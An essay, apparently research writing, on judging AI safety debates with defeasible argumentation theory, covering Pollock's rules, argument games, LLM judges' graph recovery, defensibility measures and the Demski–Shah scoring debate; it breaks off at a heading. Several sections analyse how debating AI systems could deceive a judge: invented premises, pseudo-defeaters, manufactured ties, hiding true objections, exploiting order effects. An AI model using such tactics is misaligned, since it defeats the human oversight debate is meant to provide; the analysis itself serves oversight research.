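Suppose Alice adds, falsely, that the software vendor has admitted the update was faulty. If this claim enters the graph as a premise, it is automatically undefeated under Pollock's rules. Bob can still argue that a faulty update need not have caused this outage, since that inference is defeasible, but he cannot attack the invented admission.

His obvious reply is that the vendor made no such admission. But that is a premise too, so the graph now contains two undefeated premises that contradict each other. This is worse than a tie, because anyone could derive any conclusion from the pair. The same was true of Smith's and Jones's claims about the weather, but here neither claim is defeated, so nothing blocks the derivation. Prakken and Horty explain that Pollock left out attacks on premises because he was interested only in what follows defeasibly from a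 consistent body of information, which the two sides of a debate seldom supply.

One repair is to allow attacks on premises. ASPIC+, a framework that Prakken and others developed partly from Pollock's ideas, builds arguments from premises and rules, as Pollock did, but adds an attack on premises, called undermining. It also allows some premises that nobody may attack. In a debate, these could be facts the judge has checked, such as a quotation from a document the judge can open. Everything else a debater asserts would be an ordinary premise, open to attack.

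With undermining, Alice's claim about the vendor and Bob's denial defeat each other if they are equally strong. This keeps the contradiction from spreading, but it also means Bob could neutralize Alice's claim just by denying it, even if the vendor really had made the admission. The outcome then depends on which premise is stronger, so the judge again has to decide whom to believe, with no help from the graph.

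Another repair is to treat each assertion as testimony. The premise is then "Alice says that the vendor admitted the fault", which the judge can verify by reading the transcript. The inference from this premise to "the vendor admitted the fault" is defeasible. Prakken and Horty treat the witnesses in their examples, such as John and Albert, the same way. Bob could rebut Alice's claim by producing the vendor's actual statement. He could also undercut the inference by showing that Alice had no access to the vendor's correspondence.

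Treating a debater's assertions as testimony fits debate better than simply letting debaters attack premises, because the judge can then reason about how reliable each assertion is. Prakken and Horty think Pollock would have treated an expert's word as a statistical inference: most experts speak the truth about their field, so this expert probably does. By the same reasoning, the strength of a debater's assertion would depend on how often similar debaters tell the truth in similar circumstances. Researchers could measure that rate on questions with known answers, and they might find that it differs greatly between quotations, figures and unsupported claims.

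Prakken gives "a witness has a reason to lie" as a typical exception to the rule that witnesses speak the truth, and in a debate both sides have a reason to say whatever wins. If that alone were an undercutting defeater, it would remove every assertion in the transcript except those the judge can check. One reply is that well-trained debaters lose when they lie, so wanting to win is a reason to be honest. This would defeat the undercutter, but it is the same claim that Irving and colleagues said needed testing. A judge who accepts testimony on this basis therefore assumes part of what debate is supposed to achieve.

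Treating assertions as testimony also makes personal attacks far more powerful. Undermining removes one premise, but evidence that Alice is unreliable undercuts everything that rests on her word. This seems right if Bob has caught her inventing a quotation. But if each debater merely calls the other a liar, their accusations form the same kind of circle as Albert's and Bob's in the witness example. All their other unsupported assertions are then provisionally defeated, and the judge learns nothing from them. A sensible rule would require evidence for an attack on credibility and limit the attack to subjects the evidence bears on.

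### From a status to a verdict

Pollock's rules assign a status to each step of reasoning, but a judge's verdict is about an answer or a debater. The judge usually has to choose one, as in the 2018 protocol. The choice is between debaters in *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building AI judges, and between answers or claims in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Pollock's rules often don't settle this choice. Under them, the judge should believe neither side in a tie, and sometimes every argument for either answer is defeated.

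A less obvious problem is that an undercutting argument can defeat one debater's argument without supporting the other's answer. Suppose Bob answers that the power fault caused the outage, and Alice never mentions the time zone. B1 then defeats A1, but it shows only that the timing is a poor reason to blame the update. Bob has given no argument that the power fault caused the outage, so the graph supports neither answer. A judge can reasonably vote for Bob because he made a good objection, but should not conclude that his answer is true.

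Anyone who uses statuses to pick winners therefore needs an extra rule for ties, and the choice of rule affects how debaters behave. The judge could toss a coin, or could place the burden of proof on one side, so that Alice loses unless her answer is undefeated. With the burden of proof on Alice, Bob can win just by creating a tie, for example by flatly denying one of her premises. With a coin toss, a tie gives him an even chance in a debate he would otherwise have lost. Both rules reward the debater with the worse case for creating a tie, though the coin toss does so less.

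Some systems don't force a choice at every stage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge shares current beliefs with the debaters between turns and can ask them questions. The paper proposes that debate can be useful even when it doesn't settle a question, as long as the judge isn't confidently wrong. A judge who reports probabilities can express doubt that a vote for one side would hide. But "provisionally defeated" doesn't mean "50% likely". Prakken and Horty note that Pollock denied that degrees of justification follow the laws of probability, so converting statuses into probabilities would require another decision that his theory leaves open.

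### How well language models recover the graph

A language model that judges a debate has to work out for itself which arguments attack or support others, even if it never writes them down. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B could do this. They used nineteen debates from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against proposals, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. People had already drawn graphs of all this material. The researchers removed the links between arguments, leaving numbered lists in the original order, and asked the models to rank the arguments by acceptability.

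For comparison, they scored the original graphs using QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate) semantics, which gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. Every argument starts with a weight, which was always 0.5 in this experiment. Its supporters raise the score and its attackers lower it, and stronger ones have more effect. If an argument has only attackers, its final score is its starting weight multiplied by one minus each attacker's score in turn.

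In the outage example, nothing attacks A2, so it keeps its score of 0.5. B1 gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and A1 gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Without A2, A1 would get only 0.25, so Alice's reply raises her claim's score but does not bring it back to 0.5. Under Pollock's 1995 rule, her reply fully reinstates A1, as if Bob had never spoken. A model's output could therefore match QuAD's exactly and still differ from Pollock's. The test is still relevant because both methods need the same links.

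Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also had the models list the links and scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of real links the model found. The table shows averages over the four models. The worked examples were three debates with step-by-step analyses of their links.

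| Debate | Arguments | Rank correlation, plain prompt | Rank correlation, worked examples | F1 for links, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

With a plain prompt, the models' rankings barely correlated with QuAD's. Worked examples helped a lot, and prompts that produced better lists of links generally also produced better rankings. When the models had to list the links step by step without worked examples, their F1 on DebatePedia was only 0.31. Both rankings and links were worse in the longer acts of the play, although these acts differ from the other debates in more than length.

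The models also relied on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing any links, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. A debater could exploit this in a model judge by choosing when to make an argument. Some disagreement with QuAD may be reasonable, though, because the plain prompt asked about logical strength as well as links. A sensible reader might rank a silly argument below a good one even if nobody had attacked it, which QuAD with equal starting weights can't do.

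These models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at related tasks. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,440 problems about ASPIC+ arguments. Most of the problems state the premises, rules and preferences formally, so the models have little prose to interpret. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. It solved 92.9% of those that compare arguments by their last defeasible rules, but only 71.8% of those that use the weakest-link principle. The two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

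When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to give the statuses of several claims, it scored 89.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got everything right in only 34.2% of the problems. An AI judge can avoid these errors by giving the finished graph to an ordinary program, which computes the statuses exactly, but it can't hand over the reading of the transcript so easily. A debate with 13 arguments contains 78 pairs, and a model that matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 74% accuracy on the parliamentary pairs would label about 20 of them wrong. This estimate is rough, because most pairs in a real debate are unrelated and may be easier to label, but a single wrong link was enough to reverse the result of the outage debate.

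### Systems that judge with argument graphs

No published experiment appears to have used Pollock's rules, or one of Dung's semantics, to judge an AI debate held to check an AI system's answer. Several similar systems either replace statuses with graded scores or leave the final decision to a language model.

Argumentative language models, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2025, use graded scores. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and can then write arguments for and against those. It also estimates each argument's strength, and a formula related to QuAD uses these estimates to calculate a final score for the claim. The method is meant to let people inspect and contest decisions, for example by challenging an argument or its estimated strength. But because the model writes both sides, the graph contains only objections that the model generated, and there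 is no opponent with an incentive to look for others.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested this approach on records of real debates between people, including arguments before the US Supreme Court, public debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The task was to answer 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how the debates turned out. A language model that read the debate and answered directly was right 74.4% of the time. Argumentative language models scored 65.7% with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

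Han and colleagues' own system did better, with 78.4% accuracy. It writes arguments from the point of view of each actual speaker, and it scores an argument's quality separately from its relevance to its target. It also starts from another AI model's guess about the answer. When they replaced that guess with a neutral 50%, accuracy fell to 74.8%, barely above the language model without a graph. The other model's guess alone was right 77.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over the language model came from that guess, and the graph added a little. Where the guess was confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

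The evidence for using a formula once a graph exists is better. Given the same arguments, links, strengths and initial guess, the formula was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a language model that decided for itself. Han and colleagues also tried using Dung's grounded semantics to mark which arguments were acceptable, and got 75.4%. But a language model made the decision after seeing those marks along with everything else, so this did not test grounded semantics as a judge. In all these tests, the correct answer was the debate's outcome, such as which side gained more support from the audience. A system could predict that well by learning what persuades people, even when the winners are wrong.

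*Rashomon Memory* (2026) does use Dung's semantics to make the decision, but the decision is about what an AI agent should remember. Language models with different perspectives propose accounts of past events and attack each other's proposals, and the system retrieves whatever is in the grounded extension. In one of its four illustrations the grounded extension is empty, because every proposal is undecided. A memory system can then report several conflicting accounts, but a debate judge who has to name a winner would have no basis for choosing one. The parliamentary study had a similar difficulty when it applied a version of preferred semantics to debates with more than a hundred arguments each. None of the proposals under discussion came out acceptable, either in the original debates or in summaries of them. Graded scores could still distinguish between proposals, so long and messy debates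 may need something like Pollock's later, graded rules.

*ARGORA* (2026) combines a graph with an ordinary AI judge. Several AI experts discuss a question, and a graded semantics picks a winner from the graph of their arguments. A language model separately picks a winner from the main arguments and a shortened transcript, without access to the graph or its scores. If the two disagree, the system looks for changes to the graph that would make its result match the language model's, and it may then override the original result. This is useful for finding disagreements, but it does not show which result was right.

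CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), which Giovannelli and Kent presented in May 2026, has the most elaborate graphs of these systems, but a language model makes the crucial judgments. Each debater keeps a graph of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, each with a strength from 0 to 1. In every round, the debaters challenge parts of one another's graphs, and the defender can refute the challenge, concede or defer. An adjudicator, another language model, then scores the challenge and the rebuttal for logic and ethics, weighting the two as the user has chosen. If the challenge scores higher by at least a set margin, the defender has to weaken its position, and if the rebuttal does, the defender has to strengthen it. Otherwise the exchange is "unresolved", and the defender must record the uncertainty.

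In CHAL, no claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, which is close to Pollock's weakest-link rule. But CHAL calculates the strength of a debater's overall thesis by multiplying the average strength of its claims by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A thesis with one claim of strength 0.8 gets 0.4, and a thesis with four such claims gets 0.64. Pollock denied that separate arguments add up like this. The formula gives debaters a reason to keep adding claims, though weak ones lower the average.

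Giovannelli and Kent had an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debate whether free will exists, running ten debates under each of three scoring systems. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered only logic, or logic and ethics together. When the adjudicator considered only ethics, using a system based on moral duties, the believer did better, even though the debaters made similar arguments. The question has no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show which adjudicator was right. It does show that the result still depends on who decides which attacks succeed, even when every argument is drawn as a graph.

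## Arguments undefeated so far and arguments undefeated in the end

Even an accurate argument graph contains only the arguments that somebody has made, so a debate transcript can show that an answer is justified (undefeated so far) but not that it is warranted (undefeated once all possible reasoning is done). People who use debate to supervise an AI want something closer to warrant, because they will act on the answer after the debate, and an objection that nobody raised can still be correct.

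### Two ways to lose a justified conclusion

Suppose the judge of the outage debate has heard only A1 and B1, so Bob's point about the power fault stands. A technician might then find a second log that puts the fault on a different day, which would be new information. Or someone might look again at the log Bob has already produced and notice that its header gives a foreign time zone. This takes no new information, only more reasoning about what is already there. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, points out that human reasoning is open to both kinds of revision. (He calls one synchronic and the other diachronic, but he swaps the labels in a later paper, so it is safer to do without them.)

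Pollock calls a conclusion warranted if no further reasoning from the current inputs would overturn it, though new inputs still could. For a solitary reasoner, the inputs are whatever that reasoner has perceived. In a debate, it is less clear whose inputs should count. The judge has the transcript and perhaps a few documents, while the debaters may have read millions of lines of records. An answer could therefore be warranted given what the judge has seen but indefensible given what the debaters know. For oversight, it is more useful to ask whether the answer would survive every argument the debaters could build from everything they have access to. An answer that passed this test could still be false, since the records might be wrong.

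Pollock accepts that nobody can wait for warrant. Reasoning about anything complicated never finishes, and an agent has to act, so it acts on what is justified at the time. A judge has to do the same. How far the judge can rely on an argument's current status depends heavily on how the debate ended.

### The advantage of speaking last

When each statement in a debate defeats the one before it, whoever speaks last wins. Alice's opening argument therefore survives exactly when the number of statements is odd.

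The outage debate could easily continue like this. Suppose that Alice learned about the time zone from the manual for the logging software:

- B2 (Bob): That manual describes a newer version of the software.
- A3 (Alice): The machine that keeps the log received the newer version last year.

Alice's claim about the update is undefeated after A2, defeated after B2, and undefeated again after A3. If the rules give each debater the same number of statements, Bob speaks last and A1 is defeated, whether or not the update caused the outage. When both debaters can always find another reply, the result depends only on the speaking order.

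The debaters stop alternating if one of them has no defeater left. For example, the judge might open the log and read the time zone in its header. Bob cannot plausibly dispute what the judge can see, and if the rest of Alice's reply follows from it conclusively, he has nothing to attack. Irving and colleagues intend debates to end this way, and such an ending is much more informative than running out of time.

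The alternation also stops if the judge rejects a bad defeater. If Bob says only that manuals are sometimes out of date, he gives no reason to doubt this particular manual. The judge can refuse to draw a link from B2 to A2, and Alice's claim survives even though Bob spoke last. But the judge must be able to tell good objections from bad ones, and debates are held because the judge knows less than the debaters.

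Argument strength can also make the last word less important. Suppose the debaters use their best points first, so five successive statements have strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under Pollock's 1995 rule, no reply is strong enough to defeat its target, so A1 stays undefeated. Under his 2001 rule, which subtracts a defeater's strength from its target's, A1's strength after each successive statement is 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3. Each reply changes it by less than the one before. If all five statements had strength 5, A1's strength would alternate between 5 and 0. The last word is therefore decisive only when late replies are about as strong as early ones.

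Real debates also branch. If Bob makes two separate objections to A1 and Alice answers only one, she can speak last and still lose.

### An argument game with exact rules

Logicians have studied a game that resembles a debate but has a mathematically precise result. Prakken describes a version for grounded semantics, in which a proponent and an opponent draw on a fixed stock of arguments:

1. The proponent states the argument to be tested.
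2. The opponent replies with an argument that defeats the proponent's latest one.
3. The proponent replies with an argument that strictly defeats the opponent's latest one, meaning that it defeats that argument and the argument does not defeat it in return. The proponent may not repeat an argument.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3, without returning to earlier arguments, until one of them has no legal move and loses.

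A winning strategy is a plan that wins no matter what the other player does. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the tested argument is in the grounded extension, the set of arguments that grounded semantics accepts.

Prakken's proof works in both directions. If the proponent has a winning strategy, every game played with it ends with an argument by the proponent that nothing defeats, and grounded semantics accepts such arguments in its first round. These arguments defend the ones from the proponent's previous turn, so grounded semantics accepts those by the second round, and so on back to the opening argument. Conversely, if grounded semantics accepts the opening argument in its fifth round, for example, the proponent can answer any defeater with an argument accepted by the fourth round, then answer the next with one accepted by the third, and so on. After at most four replies,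 the proponent reaches an argument that has no defeater.

Requiring strict defeat puts the burden of proof on the proponent. In the tie between Smith and Jones about the weather, a proponent who starts with either man's statement loses, because no available argument strictly defeats the other man's statement. Grounded semantics likewise accepts neither statement.

AI debate has looser rules:

| | Argument game | AI debate, 2018 protocol |
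|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Whether one argument stands | Which debater or answer wins |
| Permitted replies | Only arguments that defeat the previous one | Any short statement |
| Whether a reply succeeds | Fixed in advance by the graph | Up to the judge |
| Unresolved ties | The proponent loses | The judge still picks a winner |
| When it ends | A player has no legal move | A debater resigns or the debate reaches its limit |

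A more important difference between the theorem and any actual debate is that the theorem is about strategies, which cover every possible game, whereas a transcript records only one game. Prakken gives an example in which the opponent can choose between two replies and the proponent can answer only one. In the outage debate, suppose Bob also knows that some servers that never received the update failed at the same moment, and Alice has no answer to this. Bob wins if he mentions those servers, but if he mentions the power fault instead, Alice answers with the time zone and he has no legal move. The transcript then looks like a clear victory for A1, but A1 is not in the grounded extension, and Alice wins only because of what Prakken calls "weak play".

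Prakken describes another game in which a single transcript can establish more. This game tests whether an argument is "in" under at least one preferred labeling, which means that Pollock's 1994 rules do not defeat it outright. The opponent may return to any of the proponent's earlier arguments and attack it in a different way. She also wins if she uses one of his own arguments against him. Wu proved in 2012 that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when he wins at least one game that ends because no legal moves remain. By the end of such a game, the opponent has tried every available attack.

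This suggests that the judge learns more from a debate if the critic can return to earlier claims and continues until nothing is left to attack. But such debates could be very long, and Irving and colleagues limited debates to a single line of argument to keep them short. The game also sets a lower standard than grounded semantics, because both sides of a tie can pass.

### Perfect and imperfect debaters

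Suppose both debaters play the grounded game perfectly and can use every argument that can be built from their information. The proponent then wins exactly when the opening argument is warranted, assuming grounded semantics is the right way to decide which arguments stand. The judge does not need to see the lines of argument that nobody pursued, because a perfect opponent would have pursued any that worked.

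When debaters are imperfect, a bad argument survives if Bob forgets the servers that never received the update, and a good one may be defeated if Alice forgets the time zone. In the strict version of the game, the player who ought to win may have to find a good move at every turn, while the other player only has to wait for a mistake. A player who finds a good move 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten turns without one. Rules that let debaters return to earlier points make such mistakes less damaging.

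Training only one debater to argue better does not solve this, because a stronger Alice will win more often with bad arguments as well as good ones. Training both should help, except with flaws too hard for either to find. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. They note that it has worked well for Go and other games, but that there is no theoretical guarantee of perfect play in debate.

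### Why no program can list the warranted conclusions

Perfect play would require debaters to know when no further defeater exists, and in general no program can work this out. Pollock's *How to reason defeasibly* (1992) explains the problem and describes how he built OSCAR to cope with it.

First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A computer can list everything that follows from a set of premises by trying every proof in order and printing each conclusion it reaches. The list may never end, but every consequence eventually appears on it, and the computer never has to cross anything out because a valid proof stays valid. Pollock pointed out that for defeasible reasoning in a logic this rich, no program can list all the warranted conclusions and nothing else. He credits the underlying observation to Raymond Reiter and David Israel, both in 1980.

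Showing that a conclusion is warranted can be difficult because it can require showing that something does not exist. Suppose there is a defeasible reason to believe C, and the only thing that could defeat it is a proof of some statement S. Then C is warranted exactly when S has no proof. A computer can establish that S has a proof by finding one. But if it has checked a billion candidates without finding a proof, the next candidate might still prove S.

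Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A program that listed the warranted conclusions would make this possible, because someone could run it alongside an ordinary theorem prover and wait to see whether C or S appeared first. So no such program can exist.

Pollock therefore adopted a weaker standard, which he called "i.d.e.-adequacy". A program may draw conclusions provisionally, then retract and reinstate them any number of times, but every warranted conclusion must eventually become justified and stay justified, and every unwarranted one must eventually become unjustified and stay unjustified. He proved that a program can meet this standard if its reasons are "well behaved" in a technical sense. But the program cannot always tell when a conclusion has reached its final status. If it could,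 it could print each conclusion once it was permanently justified, which would produce the impossible list.

So no test can tell, for every debate, whether it has gone on long enough. Checking whether the judge's opinion has stopped changing, as the 2018 debate paper suggests, can only be a rule of thumb. But the 1992 result applies to reasoning with no limit on the length of arguments. If arguments were limited to a hundred words, there would be finitely many, and a computer could in principle check them all. In practice there would be far too many to check, so most real debates will run out of time long before the 1992 result matters.

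### What debate could settle with perfect play

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) makes a much more optimistic claim. It argues, by analogy with complexity theory, that debate with perfect play could answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only a modest amount of computation.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge who reads a single argument, with no opponent to challenge it, can settle only questions in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

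A simple game shows what the second debater adds. Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false. Alice wins if the formula comes out true; otherwise Bob wins. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ ways to play, far too many for a judge to examine. But if both players play perfectly, the judge can watch one game, put the 100 chosen values into the formula, and see who won. The winner is the player who had a winning strategy from the beginning. Any question in PSPACE can be translated into such a game.

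This does not conflict with Pollock's result, because a computer with enough time can answer every question in PSPACE. The PSPACE claim assumes that debates have a bounded length and that the judge can check the final step correctly, and the formula game meets both conditions. The game also gives the last player no automatic advantage, because the judge evaluates the whole formula rather than letting the latest move stand.

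The outage debate has no such formula. Alice's claim that the machine received the newer software last year is another defeasible reason, which Bob could attack if he had another turn. The PSPACE claim is therefore most relevant to debates that can end in a fact or calculation the judge can check. In other debates, a limit on length may favor whoever speaks last.

### Measuring how much attack a claim withstands

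Since nobody can establish in general that an argument has no undefeated objections, it may be more practical to measure how hard people or AI systems have tried to find one. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, propose a measure of this kind, called bounded defensibility. They define a debater's power as the amount of computation it can use multiplied by how efficiently it uses it. The defensibility of a position A is then

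δ(A) = the smallest d such that a challenger with d times the defender's power reliably defeats a defender of A.

The challenger needs at least ten times the defender's power if δ(A) is 10, and at least a tenth if it is 0.1. The challenger may choose any opposing position, including one especially easy to argue from. "Reliably" means that the challenger scores significantly better across many debates, because luck affects individual ones.

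Bricman and colleagues simulate the debates with DebateGPT, a language model they trained to argue against itself. They score the debates with ArgRank, which is based partly on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. They call their formal definition a "rudimentary sketch".

To apply the idea to the outage debate, a researcher could keep Alice's computing budget fixed and give Bob the same budget, then two, four and eight times as much, running fifty debates at each level. Suppose Bob starts to win reliably at four times Alice's budget because he then finds the servers that failed without the update. If the two debaters are equally efficient, δ is at most 4. If Bob never wins reliably, the researcher cannot conclude that δ is more than 8, because a different challenger might have succeeded. But knowing that a claim survived fifty attacks by an opponent with eight times the budget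 is much more useful than knowing only that it survived one debate.

A false claim can still score high because scores depend on the judge. If the claim appeals to the judge's prejudices, it may be very hard to defeat. Vague claims also have an unfair advantage. "The update may have contributed to the outage" is easier to defend than "the update caused the outage", but less useful. Researchers should therefore compare answers that are about equally specific.

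Measuring only the debaters' relative power is also a problem. Bricman and colleagues assume that multiplying both debaters' power by the same amount makes no difference. But suppose that finding a flaw in a claim takes a million steps of computation. A challenger with 10,000 steps will miss it, even if the defender has only 1,000. If both have a million steps, the challenger may find it. In the first case, the claim would seem to withstand a challenger with ten times the defender's power only because both debaters were weak. A report of a defensibility score should therefore include how much computation each side used.

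## Whether debaters gain by offering only arguments that would survive

What debaters say depends on what the debate rewards. If false arguments win often enough, debaters will learn in training to make them. If raising a true objection lowers a debater's expected reward, debaters will learn not to raise it. In either case, even a judge who applied Pollock's rules perfectly would get bad answers from the resulting transcripts.

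### Demski's scoring rule

In the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski tries to explain why debate might work even if clever arguments can fool the judge. Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's idea that if a plan would violate people's values, someone could explain to them why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and also assumes that "defeaters have defeaters". On this assumption, there is an explanation of what is wrong with any bad argument, and of what is wrong with any bad reply to that explanation, and so on.

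The assumption does not rule out bad replies that convince the judge for a while. Demski calls these pseudo-defeaters. Pollock would not count them as defeaters, because they give no real reason to doubt anything, but a judge can't always tell them apart from real ones.

Demski proposes a way of scoring debates to discourage pseudo-defeaters. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge considers whether the new argument would decisively defeat the previous one, assuming that nobody defeats the new argument. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

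In Demski's example, someone finds $100, and the first AI advises buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work instead. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second AI then concedes. Each AI has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1, and the second would have done better to concede at the start.

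Whether a reply is worth making depends on what the other side can do next. Suppose that a reply will convince the judge, but that the other debater will then defeat it with probability r. Looking only one step ahead, the reply is worth

1 − 2r.

The reply is worth 0.4 when r = 0.3, so the debater should make it. If r rises to 0.6, the reply is worth −0.2 and the debater should concede. The formula does not depend directly on whether the reply is true. Demski hopes that false replies are much easier to defeat than true ones, so that r is high for lies and low for honest replies.

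The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might stop before anyone exposes a lie. If the debate has a 0.1 chance of stopping after a given turn, and the other side always exposes the lie when it continues, then r, the chance of exposure, is 0.9. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, the lie is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. With a penalty of 1, it would be worth 0.1, and a debater who had run out of honest replies would do better to lie than to concede.

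### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the scoring rule could also discourage an honest debater from speaking up. Suppose the first debater says something false, and the second knows a true defeater. If the first debater has a 60% chance of defeating it with another falsehood, the second expects to lose 0.2 points by presenting it and nothing by conceding, so the second concedes and the original falsehood stands. Under ordinary zero-sum rules, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, the second debater would still have reason to present the defeater. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and that the chance of the opponent finding and using a dishonest defeater would have to stay below 50% in every case.

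Demski's essay also quotes Vojtěch Kovařík, who has written about the theory of debate, warning against abandoning zero-sum rules. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater is safer not mentioning the flaw. Demski's own rule has a similar problem when pseudo-defeaters are plentiful. Each debater can then gain 1 point only by making the other lose 2, so both do better if neither does this.

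Shah also doubted that debate needed the new scoring. In this discussion, Shah counts an answer as honest if arguments that eventually have no defeaters can justify it. This is close to Pollock's idea of a warranted conclusion, although here a defeater is whatever would convince the judge. If true answers have such arguments, and the debate is long enough to finish them, the honest debater eventually says something the opponent cannot defeat and so wins under zero-sum rules.

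Demski conceded that the advantage of the −2 penalty depends on "pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". Shah had argued that Demski's assumption implied a form of factored cognition, the hypothesis that every correct answer breaks down into smaller answers that a person can check. Demski responded by asking what Plato ate for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. The correct answer might be fish, but no argument available today could establish it. Shah conceded that debate could not produce that answer, and that the honest response would be that nobody can tell. A true answer can therefore fail to survive a debate, even between perfectly honest debaters.

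### If every argument has a convincing defeater

The two agreed about the worst case, in which a sufficiently clever debater can find a convincing reply to anything, including the truth. Shah argues that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could then make honesty the only equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by switching alone.) Honest arguments are supposed to stand out because at least some of them have no convincing defeater. If they all have one, each statement convinces the judge only until the next statement, and nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. For any honest strategy, there should be an equivalent one that is sometimes dishonest. Shah expects that either the second debater would concede after the first spoke, or they would defeat each other's arguments until the debate ended and whoever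 spoke last won.

This argument is informal, and honesty could still be only one of several equilibria. It also assumes that the debaters can find all the convincing replies. Demski thinks that a convincing reply to almost any claim probably exists among all possible strings of text, but that false ones may be harder to find. If so, training that starts with honest debaters might keep them honest, because their first clumsy lies would lose. Demski admits that it would be hard to become confident of this, and was somewhat less convinced by debate after the discussion.

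If Demski is right that false replies are harder to defend, the penalty could be set to discourage only false replies. With a penalty of d points, a convincing reply that opponents defeat with probability r is worth 1 − dr. Suppose that opponents defeat 60% of true replies and 90% of false ones. A penalty of 2 discourages both, but a penalty of 1.4 makes a true reply worth 0.16 and a false one worth −0.26. Researchers could estimate these rates on questions with known answers. But the rates will differ between subjects and change as debaters adapt to the scoring, so a penalty that works on average may still reward some false replies. And if opponents defeat true and false replies equally often, as in Shah's worst case, any penalty will discourage both equally.

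### Playing for a tie

A debater with no honest reply left may not need to refute the opponent. Demski imagines a debate about 2 + 2. The first debater reaches 4 by claiming that 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The second ignores these steps and argues that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the first debater asks which step was wrong, the second doesn't know, but says that something must be, and asks the same question back. The second debater can defend the false claim that 2 + 3 = 6 with another argument of the same kind, and keep doing this until the debate ends. A judge who couldn't add would have two arguments for incompatible answers and no way to choose between them.

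Pollock's rules do not prevent this, because rebuttal works in both directions. Suppose Bob can find nothing wrong with Alice's argument that the update caused the outage. He claims instead that an expired security certificate caused it, since the certificate ran out two minutes beforehand. If only one of these can be the cause and the arguments are equally strong, they defeat each other, as Smith's and Jones's weather reports do. Bob can therefore defeat Alice's argument just by making up a contrary claim that looks as good as hers.

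Undercutting, unlike rebutting, is asymmetric. Bob's point about the power fault attacks Alice's inference from the timing to the update, but nothing in her argument attacks his. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) builds this asymmetry into a formal game. If one argument undercuts another, and the second only rebuts the first, then only the first defeats the other.

An undercutting defeater is therefore less useful to a debater who wants a tie. The debater also has to identify something wrong with the opponent's evidence, which gives the opponent and the judge something specific to check. But Bob can still create a tie over the time zone by claiming that another manual contradicts the one Alice cites. Alice's original argument is then provisionally defeated, as it was when the two engineers disagreed about the log.

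A judge could require debaters to answer each other's arguments step by step. Shah prefers rules like this. If debaters try to steer the discussion towards their own arguments, he suggests examining both sides' arguments in parallel, which takes about twice the work. Under this rule, the second debater in the arithmetic debate would have to dispute a particular sum, and the first could attack 2 + 3 = 6. The rule helps less with the certificate, because Alice may not know enough about it to find a flaw in Bob's story.

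Demski's scoring should discourage ties, since a claim that only balances the opponent's is not decisive and earns nothing. But the judge has to assume the new argument won't be defeated, and on that assumption Bob's story about the certificate seems decisive. A judge using this scoring would have to check whether the argument under attack also counts against the attacker.

### When hiding an argument pays

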